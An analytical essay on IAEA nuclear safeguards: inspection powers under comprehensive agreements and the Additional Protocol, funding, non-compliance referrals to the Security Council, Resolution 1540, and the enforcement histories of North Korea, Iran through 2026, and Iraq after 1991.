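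The agency's strongest power under the agreement is the special inspection. It may ask for one if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, inadequate for its job. It may then seek access beyond the strategic points, including to places the state has never declared. But it must first consult the state, and the extra access requires the state's agreement. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go to arbitration. In an urgent case, the board can call on the state to act at once. If the state still refuses, nobody may enter by force, but the board can report that it is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons.

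For two decades the agency did not use its power to conduct special inspections, and its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. In February 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared material, though it expected them to be rare. Romania invited one that year to clarify the activities of its fallen communist government. The agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, but the country refused.

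### What the Additional Protocol adds

The board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. According to an IAEA brochure on strengthened safeguards, its purpose was to let the agency give credible assurance "about the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as about declared stocks. A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about much more, including its uranium mines, its exports of sensitive equipment, its factories for items such as centrifuge rotors, its plans for the next ten years, and its fuel-cycle research, even where this involves no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site and its use.

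The Protocol gives inspectors a new kind of visit called complementary access, which NTI, an American research organisation, defines as access to places beyond those in the standard agreement. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The agency may not use these visits to check every declaration "mechanistically or systematically". Before using a visit to resolve a question or an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain. Visits take place in working hours unless the two sides agree otherwise.

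How far inspectors may go depends on how closely a place is connected to nuclear material:

| Place | What the state must allow |
|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site; mines; places with declared material outside nuclear plants | Access |
| Declared research centres and factories elsewhere that have no nuclear material | Access or, if the state cannot provide it, every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
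| Anywhere else the agency names | Access to take environmental samples or, if the state cannot provide it, every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means |

The last row describes the broadest right in the system, because it could in principle apply to a farm, a barracks or a private house. But what inspectors may do there is tightly limited. They may take samples of soil, water, air or vegetation, or wipe surfaces with a cloth. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open, and they need the state's agreement for anything more. A laboratory can tell from a few particles of uranium whether someone has enriched it and how far, but not who met in the building or what they talked about.

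The Protocol mentions sampling across whole regions, which would reach further than sampling at one named place. But the agency may not seek access for this until the board has approved the method and the agency has consulted the state concerned.

A state may also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, plant security or information that would help someone build a bomb. The site's staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work it needs to rule out undeclared nuclear activity, and the state and the agency negotiate where that limit lies. When the agency wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site, in 2015, Iranian technicians wiped the surfaces themselves under the agency's monitoring. Critics thought this conceded too much to Iran, while the agency maintained that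 it could vouch for the samples.

Neither text gives inspectors the power to arrest anyone, compel testimony, seize private papers or intercept messages.

### The state in between

An IAEA inspector's counterpart is almost always a government office. Under INFCIRC/153, each state must run its own system to account for nuclear material. Plant operators report to that office, which reports to the IAEA. The agency checks the results partly by taking its own measurements. In the European Union, the Euratom inspectorate does much of this work for the member states. A plant manager who keeps poor records will therefore usually answer to a national regulator, under national law.

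International inspectors also need domestic law to give them access, because a treaty between a government and the IAEA does not by itself oblige a private firm to admit them. Britain, which accepted the Additional Protocol voluntarily as a nuclear-weapon state, provided for this in the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000. The Act lets the government require people to provide information that the Protocol calls for. It gives IAEA inspectors a legal right to enter the places the Protocol covers and makes it an offence to obstruct them. It also punishes the unauthorised disclosure of information collected under the Act. British courts try these offences, and the IAEA has no power to fine or prosecute anyone.

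The United States, also a volunteer, added further protection. Under a law Congress passed in 2006, the government must ask a judge for a warrant if the owner of a private site refuses to admit inspectors. The United States also kept the right to exclude any activity it considers important to national security, which non-nuclear-weapon states cannot do under the model text.

Through these laws, the regime reaches individuals as well as governments. A researcher who designs reprocessing equipment may have to fill in a form, and a company director who hides a centrifuge workshop could end up in court. But the obligation depends on the person's nuclear work, and they can contest it before a domestic judge. The right to contest it offers little protection where courts are not independent, and the Protocol does not improve those courts. It does not, however, give a dictatorship any new power over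 people without nuclear connections.

### Inspectors, money and results

The agency is small for a body with worldwide duties. Its core group is "over 275 inspectors", according to an undated IAEA brochure. The IAEA reports that in 2023 they and their colleagues spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verification visits. That averages about 39 people in the field worldwide each day.

The IAEA made more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, according to its safeguards statement for that year. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 visits in 191 states, almost 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The number of visits has hardly changed since 2018, when there were 3,011, but the number of commercial satellite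 images the agency used rose from 1,768 in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025.

Inspectors seldom use the Protocol's extra access. They made 183 such visits in 2018, about 6 per cent of the total, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the agency's regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. This is about 39 per cent of its operating budget and less than €1 million for each state under safeguards. Some governments contribute more voluntarily. The secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with inflation, but member states refused, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high.

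Some members do not pay even the agreed amount on time. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a June statement, warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for the year. The agency was still operating in November. An inspectorate that depends on annual payments from the states it inspects is in no position to amass power. That dependence could also leave it too poor to do its job, and it gives the largest contributors influence that small states lack.

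As of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol into force, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026). That leaves Equatorial Guinea as the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT without a comprehensive agreement.

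Each year the agency publishes a technical conclusion about each group of states. For 2024 it gave 75 states its best result, the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others with a Protocol, its conclusion covered only declared material because it was still checking whether they had anything undeclared. It drew the same limited conclusion for 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol.

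These conclusions do not depend on a state's political support. Ukraine had wide Western support in 2025, and the agency found no sign that it was misusing material. It still did not receive the broader conclusion, because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from checking some of its declared material. Morocco, a monarchy, received the broader conclusion for the first time in 2024.

### Growth after 1991

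The inspectors' powers grew after 1991, and someone who feared a gradual slide towards general surveillance could point to the 1990s as its start.

Two things limited the growth of inspectors' powers. First, the Protocol covers only nuclear activity and the means of carrying it out, so the added powers help inspectors do the same job better. Second, each state had to consent to the larger powers. A state that declined the Protocol kept its old agreement and inspections, and 47 states with safeguards agreements were still in that position in mid-2025.

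The agency can do little without a state's consent, as its dealings with small states show. Since the 1970s, countries with almost no nuclear material have been able to sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most reporting and, in its original form, the agency's right to inspect. The board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version in operation. The agency cannot impose the new one and has instead stopped drawing any conclusion about those states.

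Consent does not explain all of the growth, however. When the board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could cover undeclared material, it was interpreting agreements already in force, so no state had to sign anything. In 1995 the agency began taking environmental samples at places its inspectors could already visit, having concluded that existing agreements allowed it. The text supports this reading well, since INFCIRC/153 covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, but inspections still became broader than governments were used to.

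The American international lawyer Daniel Joyner objected more fundamentally during the dispute over Iran's past weapons research. He argued that a standard agreement authorises the agency to check whether nuclear material has gone to weapons, and that investigating explosives tests or computer models without such material exceeds its legal mandate. The agency answered that it could hardly judge whether a country was hiding material while ignoring signs of a bomb design. The agency has the better practical case, but Joyner identified where the mandate could most easily expand. Even so, the disputed activities were steps towards building a nuclear weapon, and the board closed that inquiry in December 2015.

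Governments have also disputed whether the agency should inspect all countries alike. The agency used to decide how much to inspect mainly by the type of plant. It now also assesses each country as a whole, looking at the routes by which the country could get material for a bomb and how long each would take. It classes a route of two years or less as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term, and it checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often. Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other governments complained that this approach, called the "state-level concept", would let political opinions about a country decide how closely the agency inspected it.

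The agency responded with a long clarification in 2014 and has since standardised the method. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, helped define a model secret plant so that analysts would use the same processing times for every country. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states. It reports that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and that the method changed no one's legal rights or duties. The agency does not seem to have used the method to enlarge itself, though outsiders cannot check the individual assessments, which are confidential.

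### Tips from spies

The Statute invites members to provide information they think would help, which includes tips to inspectors from national intelligence services. The governments with the best intelligence can therefore do the most to direct the agency's attention, and they will naturally direct it towards their rivals.

Iran has made this complaint more often than any other country. In the years after 2005, it dismissed as forgeries the documents about alleged weapons studies that the United States and others had given the IAEA. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the agency, complained that some of the governments that supplied the documents would not let him show them to Iran, so Iran was expected to answer evidence it could not examine. In 2020 Iran refused for months to admit inspectors to two sites, partly because, it said, the questions came from hostile intelligence services. Iranian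 officials have also accused the agency, without publishing proof, of leaking the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

The agency replies that it treats a tip as a reason to ask questions and looks for its own confirmation. For example, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there early in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. According to the IAEA, Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation for this site or two others as of May 2025.

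Sampling can correct false accusations about material but not a biased choice of targets. If Israel reports on Iran and nobody reports on Israel, which is outside the NPT, scrutiny may be one-sided even if every sample is sound. This serious unfairness gives suspected states a reason to distrust inspectors. But the intelligence that governments volunteer gives inspectors no new legal rights, and they still need a basis in the safeguards agreement or the Protocol to enter a building.

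### Pressure to sign

At the 2026 Review Conference, negotiators argued over how voluntary the Protocol should be. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the successive drafts, shows that the last version called accepting the Protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision" and described it as binding only once in force. An early draft had called the standard agreement and the Protocol together the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had both, but the negotiators dropped that sentence. The blogger regretted this and thinks the combination should be the standard for every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

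Many governments agree. The EU told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the two agreements together "represent the current verification standard". Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna called on every state without a Protocol to bring one into force (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

Supplier countries also give others a material reason to accept a Protocol. Since 2011, Nuclear Suppliers Group rules have generally required a country to have one before it can buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, although they accept a regional inspection system as an interim alternative. That exception helps Brazil, which has such a system with Argentina. Brazil has long declined to accept more inspection while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and Egypt objects to taking on new duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. Both have refused a Protocol for decades without being invaded or cut off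 from ordinary trade, even though Brazil enriches uranium. Refusal has brought these countries diplomatic pressure and less access to a few sensitive technologies, but they still have a real choice.

Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016 until 2021, according to an IAEA (2025) report. Because it had never ratified the Protocol, it could drop it while remaining in the NPT, but it could not do the same with the standard agreement. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, answered that a national law can create duties inside Iran but none for the agency, and that the standard agreement remained in force (IAEA (2025)). Inspectors still did not get back into the bombed enrichment plants. The agency told its board that it stopped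 all field inspections in Iran when war returned in February 2026 (IAEA (2026)).

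## How violations are punished, and by whom

The IAEA's own penalties are small. In June 1994 its board cut off technical aid to North Korea, except for medical projects, and North Korea left the agency three days later. Harsher penalties have to come from governments, acting through the UN Security Council or on their own.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. If the board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to correct the violation at once and inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board decides by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto.

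Somebody can stop a case at every stage. The accused state can keep inspectors away from the evidence. The director general needs the board's support for another four-year term, which gives him a reason to word reports cautiously. A majority of the board can decline to call a breach "non-compliance". Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that this term has no agreed definition. He takes it to mean a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement.

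The board only has to show that the agency cannot rule out that a state has put nuclear material into a bomb, not prove that the state did so. Carlson thinks this lower standard is necessary because inspectors will almost never find a finished weapon. He also warns against treating every unexplained gap as proof of guilt, and wants the agency to seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

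A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China. The Council has no customs officers, banks or army, so its sanctions work only as well as governments choose to enforce them.

Between 1991 and 2011 the board reported six states, by Carlson's count. In 2026 it reported Iran again.

| State | Finding of non-compliance | Response of the Security Council |
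|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Was already disarming Iraq under the Gulf War ceasefire |
| Romania | 1992 | None; a new government had exposed its communist predecessor's secret work |
| North Korea | 1993 | Invited it to comply; no sanctions until its first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm; no penalty |
| Iran | 2005, reported in 2006 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
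| Syria | 2011 | None |
| Iran | 2025, reported in 2026 | New sanctions unlikely because of Russian and Chinese vetoes |

According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), none of the earlier cases followed the procedure in the IAEA Statute. He does not think this was altogether bad, because each case was different and needed skilful diplomacy more than a formula. But discretion over the procedure also lets governments protect friendly states.

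South Korea admitted in August 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) describes how South Korean officials then pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, to leave the enrichment out of his report, and threatened to work against his re-election. The American government, which wanted the IAEA's board to report Iran, understood that South Korea's violations were if anything worse. The board expressed serious concern about South Korea but made no finding of non-compliance. Leniency was defensible, since the scientists had enriched only about a fifth of a gram and the government cooperated after confessing. Still, the board probably would not have been so lenient with Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*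 why the board had not reported South Korea, or Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear experiments.

### A law for every state

The Security Council has also made rules for states that have done nothing wrong. The NPT binds only governments, but the Khan network had shown that private dealers could sell most of a weapons programme. On 28 April 2004 the Council responded by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540.

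The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) contains the full text of the Council's resolution. Every state must refuse to help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also pass and enforce laws that ban private groups from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, and that ban financing or assisting anyone who tries. States have to account for dangerous materials, guard them, police their borders, and control exports and transit, with criminal or civil penalties for offenders. The Council asked every government to report within six months to a new committee of Council members. It set up the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2032.

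Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that accept it, this resolution bound all 191 UN members after a vote by fifteen. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the meeting that the Council could not legislate for the world. He called it unrepresentative and noted that it could never enforce the disarmament promises of its five permanent members, because they could veto any attempt. India had objected the day before that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the UN Charter had not given it (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). India would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

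Pakistan voted for the resolution anyway, after the sponsors revised it three times. India and Pakistan generally shared its aim and soon passed the kind of laws it required, Pakistan in 2004 and India in 2005.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the hardest part of the nonproliferation regime for a state to contest, because a state cannot decline it, attach reservations or give notice of withdrawal. It also reaches further than the NPT, since it requires governments to create crimes that carry prison sentences for individuals. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that resolutions like this make law much faster than treaties do, though this one does not authorise force.

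Its scope has stayed narrow, however, covering weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials. Each state writes its own law through its own procedures. A repressive government could draft that law broadly and use it against opponents, but most such governments already had laws they could abuse. The committee cannot fine or otherwise punish a government that ignores it.

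### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell it power reactors, which never arrived. It brought its safeguards agreement into force nearly five years late, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). In May 1992 it declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, all from a single operation in 1990.

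The agency's analysis of samples showed several operations, so North Korea must have had more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite pictures then showed two undeclared buildings of a type normally used for nuclear waste. The North Koreans had planted trees to try to disguise them. Waste from the buildings might have settled the question, but North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors in.

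In February 1993 Hans Blix, the director general of the IAEA, demanded a special inspection. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The IAEA had done its part within weeks, but the Council did not act until 11 May, when it merely invited North Korea to honour its agreement, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

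American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The dispute got worse in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how much plutonium the fuel had produced. The United States proposed sanctions that would tighten in stages, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to negotiate.

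Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two large power reactors, costing about $4 billion, and the United States would arrange fuel oil deliveries. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two waste buildings. Critics in Washington complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping what it had promised never to do. Fischer thought the deal was worthwhile if it really ended the weapons programme. He was more worried by the Security Council, whose members had declared in 1992 that they would act on violations reported by the IAEA but had then shown little desire to do so.

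The deal collapsed in 2002. In October, American officials announced that North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme, and the consortium suspended its oil shipments. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had served the rest of the required three months' notice in 1993.

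North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. The UN Security Council responded to the tests with sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of oil.

That cooperation has ended. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing ones (Davenport 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The sanctions are still in force. Western governments accused Russia of hiding its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine (Lederer, *Russian veto brings an end to the UN panel*). Russia's ambassador accused the West of trying to "strangle" North Korea. The United States and ten other countries have since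 set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate. North Korea also gets money from hacking, which customs officers cannot stop. The UN panel estimated that the country's hackers stole $3 billion, including cryptocurrency, between 2017 and 2023 (cited in *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further*, by the Polish research institute PISM).

The nonproliferation regime can fail completely in one country and continue elsewhere. Nobody took over North Korea's government to enforce the ban, because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery and China did not want its neighbour to collapse, not out of respect for North Korea's rights. The Security Council's demands were limited to weapons and missiles, but its ban on selling cloth and fish hurts workers who had no say in either programme. Enforcement against North Korea therefore passes the scope test on what the enforcing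 states demanded but does badly on whom the sanctions hurt.

### Iran and a veto in reverse

The Council was much firmer with Iran. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, after the discovery of its secret enrichment programme. Iran replied that the NPT gave it a right to enrich uranium for power stations, and that nobody had shown that any uranium had gone to weapons. The Western powers answered that a country with such a record had to regain trust first. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. When Iran refused, the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions over the next four years.

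In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock of it and accept closer inspection. In return, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions.

The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had to decide what would happen if Iran cheated. Restoring sanctions would normally take a new UN Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators agreed instead that any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was in serious breach. The old sanctions would then return automatically after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. A single Western power could therefore bring back the sanctions, and Russia and China had agreed to this in advance. The arrangement, known as "snapback",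 would expire after ten years.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Meanwhile, the agency was still asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the board ruled that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate with this investigation amounted to non-compliance, according to a BBC report carried by the Saudi Gazette. Eleven members abstained. The Statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board put off deciding when to do so.

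Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the main enrichment sites. Israel's government argued that Iran was close to a bomb and that Israel's survival was at stake. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, arguing that Iran was far outside the deal's limits and had shut inspectors out. Iran answered that the United States had broken the deal first, that the Europeans had not delivered the trade they had promised, and that two nuclear-armed states had just bombed it. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China call their return invalid. Iran sells most of its oil to China, so sanctions that China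 ignores do much less damage.

### The second war and its aims

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites, and military airfields. Nuclear sites came under attack during the war too, but an attacker who only wanted to stop enrichment would not have chosen most of the other targets.

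American and Israeli leaders were ambiguous about regime change when they attacked Iran in June 2025, and more open about it in February 2026. In June 2025, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, but President Trump asked online the same day why there wouldn't be a regime change. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said one could well result. In February 2026, Trump gave several military aims, including ending Iran's nuclear ambitions and destroying its missiles and navy. He also told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished. Netanyahu said the operation would create the conditions for Iranians to take their fate into their own hands.

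This is the nonproliferation regime's worst result on the scope test, because two of the enforcing states wanted a different government in Iran, and partly justified this as a way to stop it from getting a bomb. Iran's mission to the IAEA accused the United States of trying to force the nation into "surrender" and plunder its oil (Al-Monitor (2026)).

Two facts limit the charge. Neither the IAEA nor the Security Council authorised the war or asked for a change of government, and the Americans later negotiated with the same Islamic Republic they had been bombing. A memorandum in June required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive sanctions, though not to end them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States tried to topple the government and then bargained with it, so it waged a war but did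 not establish control over the country. That is little comfort to the people it bombed, and the outcome might have been different if the government had fallen.

The June agreement did not last. US Vice-President J.D. Vance announced on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return (The Straits Times, *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks*, 2026), but they did not get into the bombed sites. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). By November the two governments were talking again, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

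### An inspectorate shut out

In June 2026 the board demanded access to the sites but did not refer Iran (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). On 9 September, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, it voted for referral by 23 to 3. Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

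The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that the Council will not act, because Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador, said on behalf of the four Western sponsors that the referral vote was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional".

As of November 2026 the inspectors had not seen the bombed plants. They visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium is since June 2025. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Its inspectors were due to visit on the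 day Israel attacked, and had to cancel.

Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. It told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was openly threatening to bomb Iranian nuclear facilities again. It has called safe access to the ruins "materially impossible". It also worries about leaks, especially since the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Its foreign ministry says the alleged non-compliance results from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

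The four Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they pointed out that Grossi sees no technical reason inspectors could not go in. They also said that the loss of knowledge about so much near-weapons-grade uranium should worry every member of the board.

The attacks cannot explain the whole breach, because the board's finding came a day before them and concerned older, undeclared sites. But Iran has good grounds to fear that anything it tells the inspectors will help a future attacker choose targets, even if nobody at the agency leaks it. Iran therefore has more reason to hide its uranium than it had before the war. The agency can do little more than make requests. It has called the situation unprecedented and asked Iran to consider gradual steps, according to Hürriyet Daily News'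 *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### Force in the hands of states

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council authorised neither war against Iran. The United States told the Council that the 2025 strikes were collective self-defence on behalf of Israel. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal. An attack on enrichment plants is hard to justify as self-defence against an armed attack, unless a threat that might materialise months or years later also counts.

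No court or council is likely to rule on the American and Israeli air raids on Iran, because the United States can veto any Security Council resolution against itself or Israel. Russia and China can veto new UN sanctions on Iran, but their vetoes cannot stop an air raid. Others can therefore object to legal punishment of Iran at several points, while military punishment depends on the American and Israeli governments.

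Those decisions have depended on what a government did, but also on who its allies are and whether it already has nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Council unanimously condemned the first attack but imposed no penalty, and it did nothing about the second. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear plants since it tested a weapon. After India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. South Korea, an American ally, was not even formally found in violation.

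Goldschmidt proposed a way to make punishment less arbitrary. The UN Security Council would agree in advance on general resolutions that would apply to any state the IAEA board found in non-compliance. States in good standing would have nothing to fear from them. This would be fairer because the permanent members would have to commit themselves before they knew who the offender was, but that is also why they have not done it. The snapback of UN sanctions came closest, but it applied only to Iran and only for ten years.

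In 1946, governments kept force for themselves and refused to create an armed authority, although an agency with its own bombers might have been more even-handed. The inspectors therefore cannot coerce anyone, and the strongest states decide whom to punish and how far to go. In Iran, those states' actions went well beyond dealing with uranium.

How governments punish violations affects what other governments learn. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested six nuclear devices, and is now under sanctions that Russia no longer helps to monitor. Iran has stayed in the treaty and has not tested a device, yet air strikes have killed its supreme leader.

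## Iraq from 1991 to 2004

Iraq is the case where enforcing a weapons ban came closest to governing a country. After 1991, UN inspectors could demand entry to almost any building in Iraq. Members of the Security Council decided what the country could import, and from 1996 a UN account held the money from its legal oil sales. In 2003 a US-led coalition invaded, arguing mainly that Iraq still had banned weapons, and ruled the country for more than a year.

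### What inspectors missed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings, which it had not declared. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, argues in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq could not have done most of that work there if inspectors had had the access the Additional Protocol later gave them.

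American intelligence knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also producing uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023). Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer, was later a deputy leader of the inspections in Iraq. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, British intelligence concluded after the 1991 war that Iraq could have made its first bomb by 1993 if the fighting had not interrupted the work. The IAEA's narrow mandate had spared other countries from intrusive inspection, but it had also allowed Iraq to hide a bomb programme.

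### Terms for a defeated state

The inspections did not expose Iraq's programme. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a UN-authorised coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining.

Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and everything it had for developing nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it had. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites and could add any location to Iraq's list. The IAEA would do the same for nuclear work, with UNSCOM's help.

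Large parts of the resolution had nothing to do with these weapons. Iraq had to respect its border with Kuwait, renounce terrorism and use income from its oil exports to pay for the damage from its invasion. The Council also declared Iraq's repudiation of its foreign debts void. It would lift the 1990 embargo on Iraq's exports once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in deciding whether to relax the embargo on imports, it would consider the "policies and practices" of Iraq's government, a phrase that could cover anything the government did. Unlike the NPT, the resolution therefore fails the test of scope on its wording alone.

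Iraq accepted because it had lost the war. It could not reject inspectors by nationality, as countries can under an ordinary safeguards agreement, or limit how long they stayed. Kelley thinks inspectors had not had such extensive rights anywhere since Germany in 1945.

The Iraqi government resisted the terms by cheating. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only what the IAEA already knew about. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn, looking for documents. Iraqi officials took back what the inspectors had seized at the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the papers, and the Iraqis held them in the car park for several days. The papers from the raids included two progress reports on the bomb programme.

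The inspectors did what the Council had sent them to do. Baute reports that by early 1994 no weapon-usable nuclear material remained in Iraq and the buildings designed for the bomb programme were gone. By October 1997, the IAEA had counted about 500 site inspections and more than 5,000 person-days of work.

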